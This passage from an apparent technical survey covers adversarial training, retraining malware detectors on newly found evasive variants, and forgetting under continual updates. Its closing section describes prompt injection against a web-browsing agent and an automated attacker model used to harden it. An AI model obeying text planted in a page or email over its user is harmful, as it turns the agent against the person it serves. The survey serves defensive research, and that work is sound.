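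The direction converges slowly, with an error on the order of $\ln\ln t/\ln t$ after $t$ steps, and this rate is exact for one two-point dataset. After a million steps, that expression is still about 0.19. The loss falls faster and, for any given dataset, is at most a constant times $1/t$, up to logarithmic factors.

Their next theorem seems to contradict this. For any $c$ between 0 and 2 and any number of steps $T > 64/c$, there is a separable dataset on which the loss after $T$ steps is still above a positive constant that depends only on $c$, whatever constant step size is used. If training on this dataset continues forever, the loss goes up infinitely often. In ordinary logistic regression, by contrast, the loss eventually decreases at every step, and a well-chosen large step size speeds up convergence from about $1/T$ to about $1/T^2$.

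The dataset consists of a single example,

$$x = \big(2,\; \tfrac1q,\; \dots,\; \tfrac1q\big), \qquad q = 4T^2,$$

with $q^2$ small features. The attacker can reverse the sign of every small feature, so the best classifier ignores them and relies on the first. But gradient descent starts by giving them all a little weight. For $T = 200$ and $c = 0.5$, there are 25.6 billion small features. After one step of size $\eta$ from zero, the unattacked example scores $2.5\eta$, and the attack lowers the score by about $40{,}000\eta$.

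The next steps push the small weights back toward zero but overshoot, so the weights keep switching signs. Each overshoot is tiny, but the attacker exploits all 25.6 billion at once. A very small step size would limit the damage, but then the useful first weight would hardly grow in 200 steps.

Feng and Paudice explain that their two results are compatible because the constant in the $1/t$ rate depends on the dataset. On a fixed dataset, the loss approaches zero as training continues. But no single constant works for all datasets, and the dataset in the theorem depends on $T$, with a number of features that grows like $T^4$. A defender therefore cannot set in advance a number of training steps that suffices for every separable problem.

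Charles and colleagues give a rate that holds for all datasets with the same $\gamma$ and $\alpha$, because they limit the Euclidean length of the attacker's change. In Feng and Paudice's example, the attacker moves each feature by only 0.5, but the combined change has a Euclidean length of about 80,000. The $DG/\sqrt T$ bound also becomes useless with gradients of that size. A spammer who may change at most ten words is much closer to Charles and colleagues' attacker, since with binary features the change has length at most $\sqrt{10}$, regardless of the size of the filter's vocabulary.

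### What remains for neural networks?

For neural networks, the loss is not convex in the weights, and the attacker's problem may have many local maxima. Most general guarantees therefore show convergence to a *stationary point*, where the gradient of the robust loss is close to zero. Such a point may be a good solution, a poor local minimum or not a minimum at all.

Li, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *PAD*, set out conditions under which a guarantee of this type is possible for malware detection. They add a second network that gives each input a score $\psi(x')$ for how unusual it looks. During training, the attacker maximises the detector's loss minus a penalty,

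$$J(w, x') = l(w, x') - \lambda\,\psi(x').$$

They assume that the gradient of $l$ with respect to the input changes by at most $L_{xx}$ per unit of distance, and they design the second network so that $\psi$ curves upwards at a rate of at least $M$. If $\lambda M > L_{xx}$, the penalty's curvature is greater than any upward curvature in the loss, so $J$ is *strongly concave*, with curvature at least $\mu = \lambda M - L_{xx}$. $J$ therefore has a single peak, and gradient steps can find the best attack.

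Under these conditions, we can bound the gradient error caused by an imperfect attack. If an attack comes within $\epsilon$ of the highest value of $J$, its distance from the best attack is at most $\sqrt{2\epsilon/\mu}$. If the gradient with respect to the weights changes by at most $L_{wx}$ per unit of input distance, then training on the imperfect attack uses a gradient that is wrong by at most $L_{wx}\sqrt{2\epsilon/\mu}$.

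Let $V(w)$ be the average over the training data of the maximum of $J$, and hold the second network fixed. If the gradient of $V$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of weight change and SGD uses a constant step size $\eta \le 1/L$, the standard analysis gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb E\,\lVert\nabla V(w_t)\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2\Delta}{\eta T} + L\eta\sigma^2 + \frac{2L_{wx}^2\,\epsilon}{\mu}.$$

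Here $\Delta$ is how far $V$ starts above its minimum, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the stochastic gradient. With a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, the first two terms go to zero as training continues, but the third does not. For $L_{wx} = 1$, $\mu = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the third term is 0.04, so the bound never guarantees a gradient norm below 0.2. Only better attacks or a larger $\mu$ can reduce this limit.

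Increasing $\lambda$ makes $\mu$ larger, which improves the convergence guarantee, but it also penalizes the simulated attacker more for unusual inputs, so the guarantee applies to a weaker attacker. Because $V$ subtracts the attacker's penalty from the loss, a stationary point of $V$ need not be a stationary point of the adversarial risk, as in the example of the attacker with costs. The second network also learns during training, on its own loss. This changes $V$ from step to step, so the bound does not cover the full procedure.

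The conditions also require practical changes. Li, Cui and colleagues replace ReLU activations with smooth ones, which slightly lowers accuracy in their preliminary experiments. Because finding the best attack on discrete program features is NP-hard, they let the attack use intermediate values during training and rely on the second network to flag inputs that look abnormal. The trained system resisted most of the attacks they tried. It was weaker against an attacker who made many versions of a malicious program, each imitating a different benign one, and then used whichever version evaded detection.

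Unless P equals NP, no efficient method can solve every min-max problem. One special case is a problem in which the defender's weights have no effect. Solving such a problem means solving the attacker's maximisation problem, and maximising a general non-concave function is NP-hard.

Gradient methods can fail even when the solution is obvious. Consider $\min_w \max_\delta w\delta$ with no limit on $\delta$, where the solution is $w = \delta = 0$. If both sides take simultaneous gradient steps of size $\eta$, each step multiplies their distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the distance grows 145-fold in 1,000 steps. If $\delta$ is instead limited to $[-1, 1]$ and the attacker finds the exact maximum before each step, the defender minimizes $|w|$, and $w$ settles to within one step of zero. Finding the exact maximum before each update removes one source of instability,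 but it is possible only when the attacker's problem is easy.

Some proofs show that training reaches a low robust loss for neural networks. The early ones require very wide networks with a particular initialisation, and they assume that an oracle supplies optimal attacks. A later proof for two-layer networks works for any width and initialisation and bounds the number of PGD steps per attack. However, it changes the loss that the attack maximises and assumes that a perfectly robust solution exists. Another approach defines the attacker as a fixed algorithm, such as 40 gradient steps, instead of a true maximiser. If the algorithm's output changes smoothly with the network's weights, the defender can differentiate through it and reach a stationary point by ordinary methods. The guarantee does not cover stronger attackers.

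Feng and Paudice's experiments suggest that theory for ordinary training will not transfer easily to adversarial training. They trained several types of network on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and tracked the *sharpness*, the largest curvature of the loss in the weights. In ordinary training, sharpness typically rises and then stays near $2/\eta$, the value above which steps become unstable. In adversarial training, it also rose at first but then fluctuated with a downward trend. Random changes to the data at each step did not have this effect, so it seems to depend on the attacks. Feng and Paudice prove a similar difference for a model with only two parameters and leave a general explanation to future work.

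## What happens in experiments when models are updated on newly found attacks?

After a model is updated on newly found attacks, fresh attacks may still get through, or old attacks may start to work again, which researchers call *forgetting*. Experiments on malware detectors mostly address the first problem. Researchers add attacks in rounds and then retrain, so these experiments test versions of full retraining rather than one-at-a-time updating. Experiments on image classifiers measure forgetting, but each update covers a whole new type of attack. The best evidence on single-example updates is mathematical and concerns linear models.

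### Retraining PDF detectors on working malware

In *How Robust is Robust ML?*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) repeatedly retrained detectors of malicious PDF files on newly found attacks. In each round, an attack program called EvadeML started from 40 malicious training files and searched for altered versions that evaded the current detector. It used a sandbox to check that these versions were still malicious, since an altered file is useful to an attacker only if it still does harm. The researchers then added the new attacks to the roughly 10,000 original files and all earlier attacks, and refitted the detector.

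They then ran EvadeML afresh on 100 malicious files that had not been used in training. SL2013, a support vector machine detector with about 6,000 binary features, withstood the attack on 16 of them before retraining and on 96 after ten rounds. By then, EvadeML could no longer find an evasive variant of any of the 40 training files. The attack began to fail noticeably only after six rounds.

The table gives the percentage of test files on which EvadeML failed, for four detectors and three kinds of retraining.

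| Detector | No retraining | Retrained on EvadeML | Retrained on simulated attacks | Simulated attacks with some features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 96 | 62 | 87 |
| Hidost | 2 | 99 | 70 | 100 |
| PDFRate, numerical features | 2 | 96 | 100 | not tested |
| PDFRate, binary features | 100 | not needed | 100 | 100 |

The simulated attacks come from coordinate greedy, the search that Li and Vorobeychik used as their oracle. It changes a file's features directly without producing an actual PDF. After SL2013 was retrained on these attacks, EvadeML could still evade it with 38 of the 100 files. RAD's guarantee does not cover this gap between simulated and real attacks.

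Tong and colleagues narrowed the gap by identifying *conserved features*, which an attacker cannot change individually without breaking the malware. SL2013 has only eight. Barring the simulated attacker from changing these features raised SL2013's result from 62% to 87% and Hidost's from 70% to 100%.

Detectors retrained with the realistic attack EvadeML as the oracle did badly against other attack programs. MalGAN evaded most of them every time, but it never evaded the detectors retrained on simulated attacks with the conserved features fixed. Against Reverse Mimicry, the SL2013 detector withstood 25% of attacks after retraining on EvadeML and 89% after retraining on these simulated attacks. For Hidost, the figures were 28% and 97%.

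Retraining on EvadeML attacks hardly affected accuracy on unaltered files. Retraining on simulated attacks without conserved features reduced it more, especially when the detector had to keep false alarms very rare.

RAD's bound does not apply to the detectors retrained on EvadeML, although they performed well against that attack. The bound requires the oracle's response for every malicious training instance, and EvadeML attacked only 40 of the 5,586. Attacking all of them would have taken far more computation, since EvadeML may test up to 960 versions of a single file.

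### When new attacks run out

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, August 2026) reports a similar experiment on Android malware with a stronger attacker. Its attack program learns a general strategy for altering malware, whereas earlier programs searched for changes to each file separately. After practising on detectors of the same kind trained on different data, it evaded undefended detectors 96.6% of the time within twenty attempts.

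One experiment hardened a detector through 15 rounds of retraining. Each round trained a new attacker with full access to the current detector, added all the distinct attacks it produced along the way to the detector's training data, and then refit the detector. Afterwards, less than 17% of attacks succeeded, whether they came from this attack program or from an older one that picks changes greedily. Retraining on the older program's attacks instead left the detector more than five times as vulnerable to the newer program.

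These rounds also exposed a problem with RAD's stopping rule. When the attacker got the same amount of training in every round, the number of new attacks collapsed after five rounds. When McFadden and colleagues doubled the attacker's training every five rounds, it kept finding new attacks through all 15. A defender who kept the amount of training fixed might have taken the drop to mean that retraining was nearly finished, when a longer search could still find many more attacks.

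*Phantomware* (2026) makes the same point formally, arguing that no attack program is guaranteed to find an evading version of every malicious program in a finite number of steps, even when such versions exist. With few enough binary features, a defender could in principle check every feature vector. But many vectors correspond to no working program, and finding the ones that do may require an open-ended search through programs.

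In McFadden and colleagues' tests, the robustness gained in training shrank as attackers became able to make kinds of alterations that the defender had not trained on.

Li, Akil and Bertino found a stronger form of this effect in their Windows malware detector. PGD still succeeded every time after training on programs rewritten by MalGuise, and training on PGD attacks did not reliably help against MalGuise. Protection against PGD also depended on the size of the changes used in training. When PGD made changes four times as large as those in training, it succeeded 70% of the time against one version of the detector, at a false-alarm rate of 2%. Training the same version on the larger changes reduced this to 9%.

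### Updates that undo earlier hardening

Malware changes over time, so a detector needs regular updates even if nobody attacks it directly. McFadden and colleagues tested how such updates affect a hardened detector. They used *active learning*, in which analysts label selected recent programs and the detector trains on them. This restored the accuracy the detector had lost as malware changed, but made it less robust. An update that contains no attacks can therefore weaken a detector's protection against them.

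The remedy was to run one more hardening round on the malware collected in each period and add the resulting attacks to the update. The detector then kept its accuracy over time and its robustness.

In Li, Akil and Bertino's experiment, each monthly update used a fixed set of older programs plus 500 recent ones, and dropped the recent programs from previous months. The researchers then ran new attacks on the following month's malware. They measured how well robustness carries over to new malware, but not whether the detector still blocked attacks from earlier months.

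Generating the attacks took most of the time. An ordinary update took about 15 minutes. Rewriting the recent malware with MalGuise raised this to 46 minutes, and rewriting the older malware as well raised it to more than 18 hours. This explains the appeal of reusing old attacks, although the version of the defence that reused them also lost much of its ability to detect unaltered malware.

None of these studies took SGD steps on one new attack and then searched for the next. Tong and colleagues, whose co-authors include Li and Vorobeychik, describe Mądry and colleagues' interleaved training as equivalent to retraining if SGD continues on new attacks as they are added. They don't specify what happens to the old attacks while SGD continues.

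### Forgetting after updates on single examples

*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) studies this question for a learner that meets a series of tasks and has access to only one at a time. For each task, the learner starts from its current weights and trains until the squared error is zero. The analysis assumes that some weights $w^*$ fit all the tasks at once. If a task consists of a single example, training on it amounts to one SGD step:

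$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{y - w\cdot x}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\,x .$$

Apart from the loss function, this is one-at-a-time updating in the literal sense. The step moves the weights the smallest distance that gives $x$ its target score. It never moves the weights farther from $w^*$, but it can move earlier examples off their target scores.

Suppose the first input is $(1, 0)$ with target 0, and the second is $(0.71, 0.71)$ with target 0.71. The weights $(0, 1)$ fit both. A learner whose weights start at zero already fits the first input. Fitting the second moves the weights to $(0.5, 0.5)$, and the first input now scores 0.5 instead of 0. If the learner fits both again in the same order, the error on the first input falls to 0.25, and each further pass halves it.

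The amount of forgetting depends on the angle $\theta$ between the two inputs. If the inputs and $w^*$ have length at most 1, the average squared error after $k$ alternating fits is at most

$$\tfrac12\,(\cos^2\theta)^{k-1}\sin^2\theta .$$

When $k = 2$, the limit on forgetting after one pass is highest for inputs 45 degrees apart, where it equals 0.125. For inputs only 10 degrees apart, it is 0.015. After ten passes, the limit is still 0.008 at 10 degrees but has fallen below one millionth at 45 degrees. Similar examples therefore cause little forgetting at first, but the model needs many passes to fit them both.

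With more tasks, forgetting depends on whether the tasks repeat. Evron and colleagues construct sequences in which each task appears only once and the learner forgets almost everything, with the average squared error on earlier tasks approaching 1, the highest value possible in their setting. If the tasks repeat in a fixed cycle or at random, forgetting tends to zero.

#### How fast does repetition help?

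For random repetition, the 2022 bound on forgetting is $9(d-r)/k$, where $d$ is the number of features and $r$ is the average number of independent examples per task. With 1,000 features and one example per task, the bound guarantees an average squared error of 0.01 only after about 900,000 fits. In *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025), Evron, Levinstein and colleagues reduced the number of fits to about 9,500. They showed that fitting a whole task, however many examples it contains, is equivalent to a single SGD step on a modified loss, which let them apply sharper results about SGD.

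They also proved that random order prevents severe forgetting even if no task ever repeats, as long as there are enough tasks. One of their bounds shrinks in proportion to $1/T^{1/4}$ for $T$ tasks, regardless of the number of features. Real attackers have no reason to send attacks in random order, but a defender who stores attacks can shuffle them. This is a reason to keep a pool even when each update uses only one attack.

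Evron, Moroshko and colleagues extended the theory to classifiers in *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (2023). Their learner makes the smallest change to the weights that gives every example in the current task a score of at least 1 on the correct side. For a single attack, very small gradient steps on the hinge loss lead to the same weights if they continue until the loss reaches zero.

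The loss on old tasks can be high here too. One example uses inputs of length 1 spread evenly around a circle that lies slightly above the origin. A weight vector of length 10 pointing straight up gives every input a score of 1. But a learner that goes around the circle once, fitting each input in turn, keeps turning its weights towards the latest input. As the number of inputs grows, the worst loss on old inputs does not fall and appears to approach the highest value the theory allows. Here that is a squared hinge loss of 100, which means a score of −9 on an attack that should score at least 1.

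This matters for a defender who skips attacks already in the pool, because each attack then appears in training only once, as in the worst-case series. The safer rule from the example with two disguises avoids this by updating on old attacks whenever they succeed again. In the circle example, the margin is 0.1, so by the perceptron bound, there are at most 100 such updates.

Repeating attacks at random has a weaker guarantee. For 20 inputs on the circle, Evron and colleagues' bound ensures that the learner classifies all of them correctly, meaning that the expected worst squared loss is below 1, only after about 37,000 fits. Both limits are for the worst case, and actual training may be much faster. They still suggest that a defender should test the pool regularly and update on the attacks that work again, because returning to old attacks at random wastes many updates on ones the filter already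 blocks.

Training on each attack to completion may not be the defender's best choice either. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification* (2025) studies tasks that repeat in a fixed cycle and get a fixed number of gradient steps each time. If one linear classifier can separate all the tasks, the weights converge in direction to the classifier with the largest margin across all tasks. Fitting each task completely before moving on can lead to a different classifier with a smaller margin.

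#### Penalties and replay in theory

Penalising changes to the weights can also limit forgetting. A weak penalty is not enough, because the circle example applies to the smallest-change rule, which Evron and colleagues derived from such a penalty. A common refinement penalises changes more heavily for weights that matter more to earlier predictions, as measured by Fisher information. Evron and colleagues proved that one such method prevents all forgetting in linear regression if a single set of weights fits every task, but they also found a simple counterexample for classification.

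*Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025) proves a stronger result for penalties that grow over time. With a suitable schedule, the loss falls in proportion to $1/k$ after $k$ randomly ordered tasks, the best rate any such method can achieve. The best earlier rate that did not depend on the number of features was $1/k^{1/4}$. Ignoring constants, after 10,000 tasks the loss falls by a factor of 10,000 under the new bound and by a factor of 10 under the earlier one. This result again assumes that one set of weights fits every task.

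*Replay* means training on old data along with the new, and RAD replays all the old data in each round. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) proves that a learner with access to all earlier data can still forget a task if the accumulated noise from later tasks outweighs that task's signal. A defender therefore has to test whether the classifier still blocks an old attack, even if that attack is in the pool.

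### New types of attack on image classifiers

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, provide the most detailed measurements of forgetting under attack. They trained a CIFAR-10 network against one type of attack and then introduced three more, one after another. The first limits the total Euclidean size of the change to an image, the second distorts the image spatially, the third limits the change to each pixel, and the fourth changes colours. After introducing each new type, they continued training from the existing weights for ten passes over the data.

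The experiments compared several ways of choosing the attacks for these passes. Plain fine-tuning used only the newest type. *Full replay* generated an attack of every known type for each image and trained on the most damaging one. *Sampled replay* picked one known type per batch, favouring those that currently caused the most errors.

Replay here differs from RAD's pool because the defender keeps the attack methods and reruns them on the current weights instead of storing the attacked images. This amounts to interleaved training with a growing list of attack types.

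Dai and colleagues also tested a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's output. If $h(x)$ is the list of scores that the network gives to the ten classes, the penalty adds

$$\lambda\,\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \max_{x'\in S(x_i)} \lVert h(x') - h(x_i)\rVert_2$$

to the training loss. They prove that the difference between a network's losses on two types of attack is limited by how far each type can move its scores, plus an error term for the finite sample. If neither type can move the scores much, a network that resists one should resist the other almost as well. In training, however, the penalty covers only the attack type in use. Under plain fine-tuning, nothing directly stops the scores from moving further under an old attack.

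The table shows accuracy in percent after the network had encountered all four attack types. Each test ran fresh attacks against the final network. The column for all four counts an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every type. The hours include the initial training.

| Method | No attack | Euclidean | Spatial | Per pixel | Colour | All four | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
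| Plain fine-tuning | 90.4 | 66.5 | 3.9 | 29.6 | 69.0 | 2.5 | 16.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning with penalty | 90.5 | 61.6 | 25.8 | 27.4 | 69.3 | 19.2 | 27.9 |
| Sampled replay | 86.6 | 68.8 | 44.8 | 36.0 | 68.1 | 29.4 | 15.7 |
| Sampled replay with penalty | 87.6 | 68.1 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 72.4 | 34.9 | 26.9 |
| Full replay | 83.6 | 66.2 | 57.5 | 37.8 | 69.3 | 36.0 | 26.8 |

With plain fine-tuning, the network lost almost all the robustness it had gained against the spatial attack. Its accuracy under that attack rose from 2.1% to 54.5% after training on it, then fell to 11.2% after training on per-pixel attacks and to 3.9% after training on colour attacks. A defender who tested only clean images and the newest attack would not have noticed, because plain fine-tuning did well on both.

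A network can also regain robustness to an earlier attack without replay. Accuracy under the Euclidean attack fell from 69.7% to 45.5% when the network trained on spatial attacks, then rose to 70.5% when it trained on per-pixel attacks. The Euclidean and per-pixel attacks both make small changes to pixel values, which probably explains why training on one helps against the other. Forgetting therefore depends on which attack comes next as well as on the number of updates.

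Replay helped more than the penalty. Adding the penalty to plain fine-tuning raised accuracy against all four types from 2.5% to 19.2%, but sampled replay alone reached 29.4% in much less time. Dai and colleagues recommend combining the penalty with sampled replay, which reached 34.9%. In their results, full replay without the penalty took about the same total time and reached 36.0%, but the combination was better on clean images and on the average over the four attacks.

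Training a new network from scratch on all four attack types reached 37.4% accuracy under the most damaging attack for each image, but took 61 hours. Fine-tuning saved more than half that time for a small loss in worst-case robustness. This is the strongest experimental argument here for updating an existing model, but it may not hold generally, because training from scratch did better than fine-tuning on the study's other two datasets.

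The penalty's effect also depended on its form. On a different image dataset, adding the penalty during fine-tuning raised accuracy against both attacks in a pair by up to 7.9 percentage points. A version that needed less computation, which used random noise instead of attacks to measure how far the scores move, often made fine-tuned networks worse.

*Defense without Forgetting* (2024) reports similar forgetting in other series of attacks. Models given plain adversarial training lost robustness to earlier attacks whatever the length or order of the series, and they lost more when the attacks went from difficult to easy. The paper's own method, which adds penalties based on a form of simulated replay, preserved more robustness to old attacks but gave models less robustness to new ones.

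### Language models

Developers of language models now use similar loops. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one for an agent that browses the web on a user's behalf. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in a web page or email to make the agent follow their instructions instead of the user's. A language model acts as an automated attacker and searches for injections that work. OpenAI then trains updated versions of the agent against this attacker, prioritizing attacks that currently succeed. OpenAI also uses the results to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model.

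In December 2025, this process uncovered a new class of attacks, and OpenAI released a retrained agent to all Atlas users. The post shows that a large developer uses repeated hardening in a widely available product, but it gives no success rates before or after the update and does not say whether training still included earlier attacks. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully "solved".

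Prioritizing successful attacks resembles the perceptron's rule of updating only on mistakes. A developer would also have to rerun earlier injections against each new version of the model to get the perceptron's protection against forgetting.

Research on forgetting in language models suggests that old examples also need to enter the training data. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a model whose output is a mixture of an old behaviour $p_o$ and a new one $p_n$:

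$$q_\beta = \beta\,p_o + (1-\beta)\,p_n .$$

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning makes the model's output match the training data as closely as possible. If the data contain only the new behaviour, the best fit gives the old behaviour a weight of $\beta = 0$, so it disappears even though the model could represent both. If old samples make up a tenth of the data, the best fit is $\beta = 0.1$. Adding the old behaviour to the model's side of the comparison but not to the data does not help.

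The analysis concerns fine-tuning in general, not attacks, but it favours the looser reading of one-at-a-time updating over the literal one. This is because the model trains on old attacks again only under the looser reading.

Preventing forgetting may not always require stored examples. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a small model learned four tasks in sequence: adding, reversing and sorting numbers, and modular addition. An extra term in the training loss discouraged changes to the model's predictions on earlier kinds of data, which the model generated itself, and forgetting disappeared. Matching the model's full range of earlier predictions worked slightly better than ordinary training on the generated text.

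It is less clear that this would preserve resistance to attacks. A model's own samples show how it usually behaves and are unlikely to contain the unusual inputs an attacker has searched for. A defender would probably have to keep those inputs, or an attack program that can produce them again.
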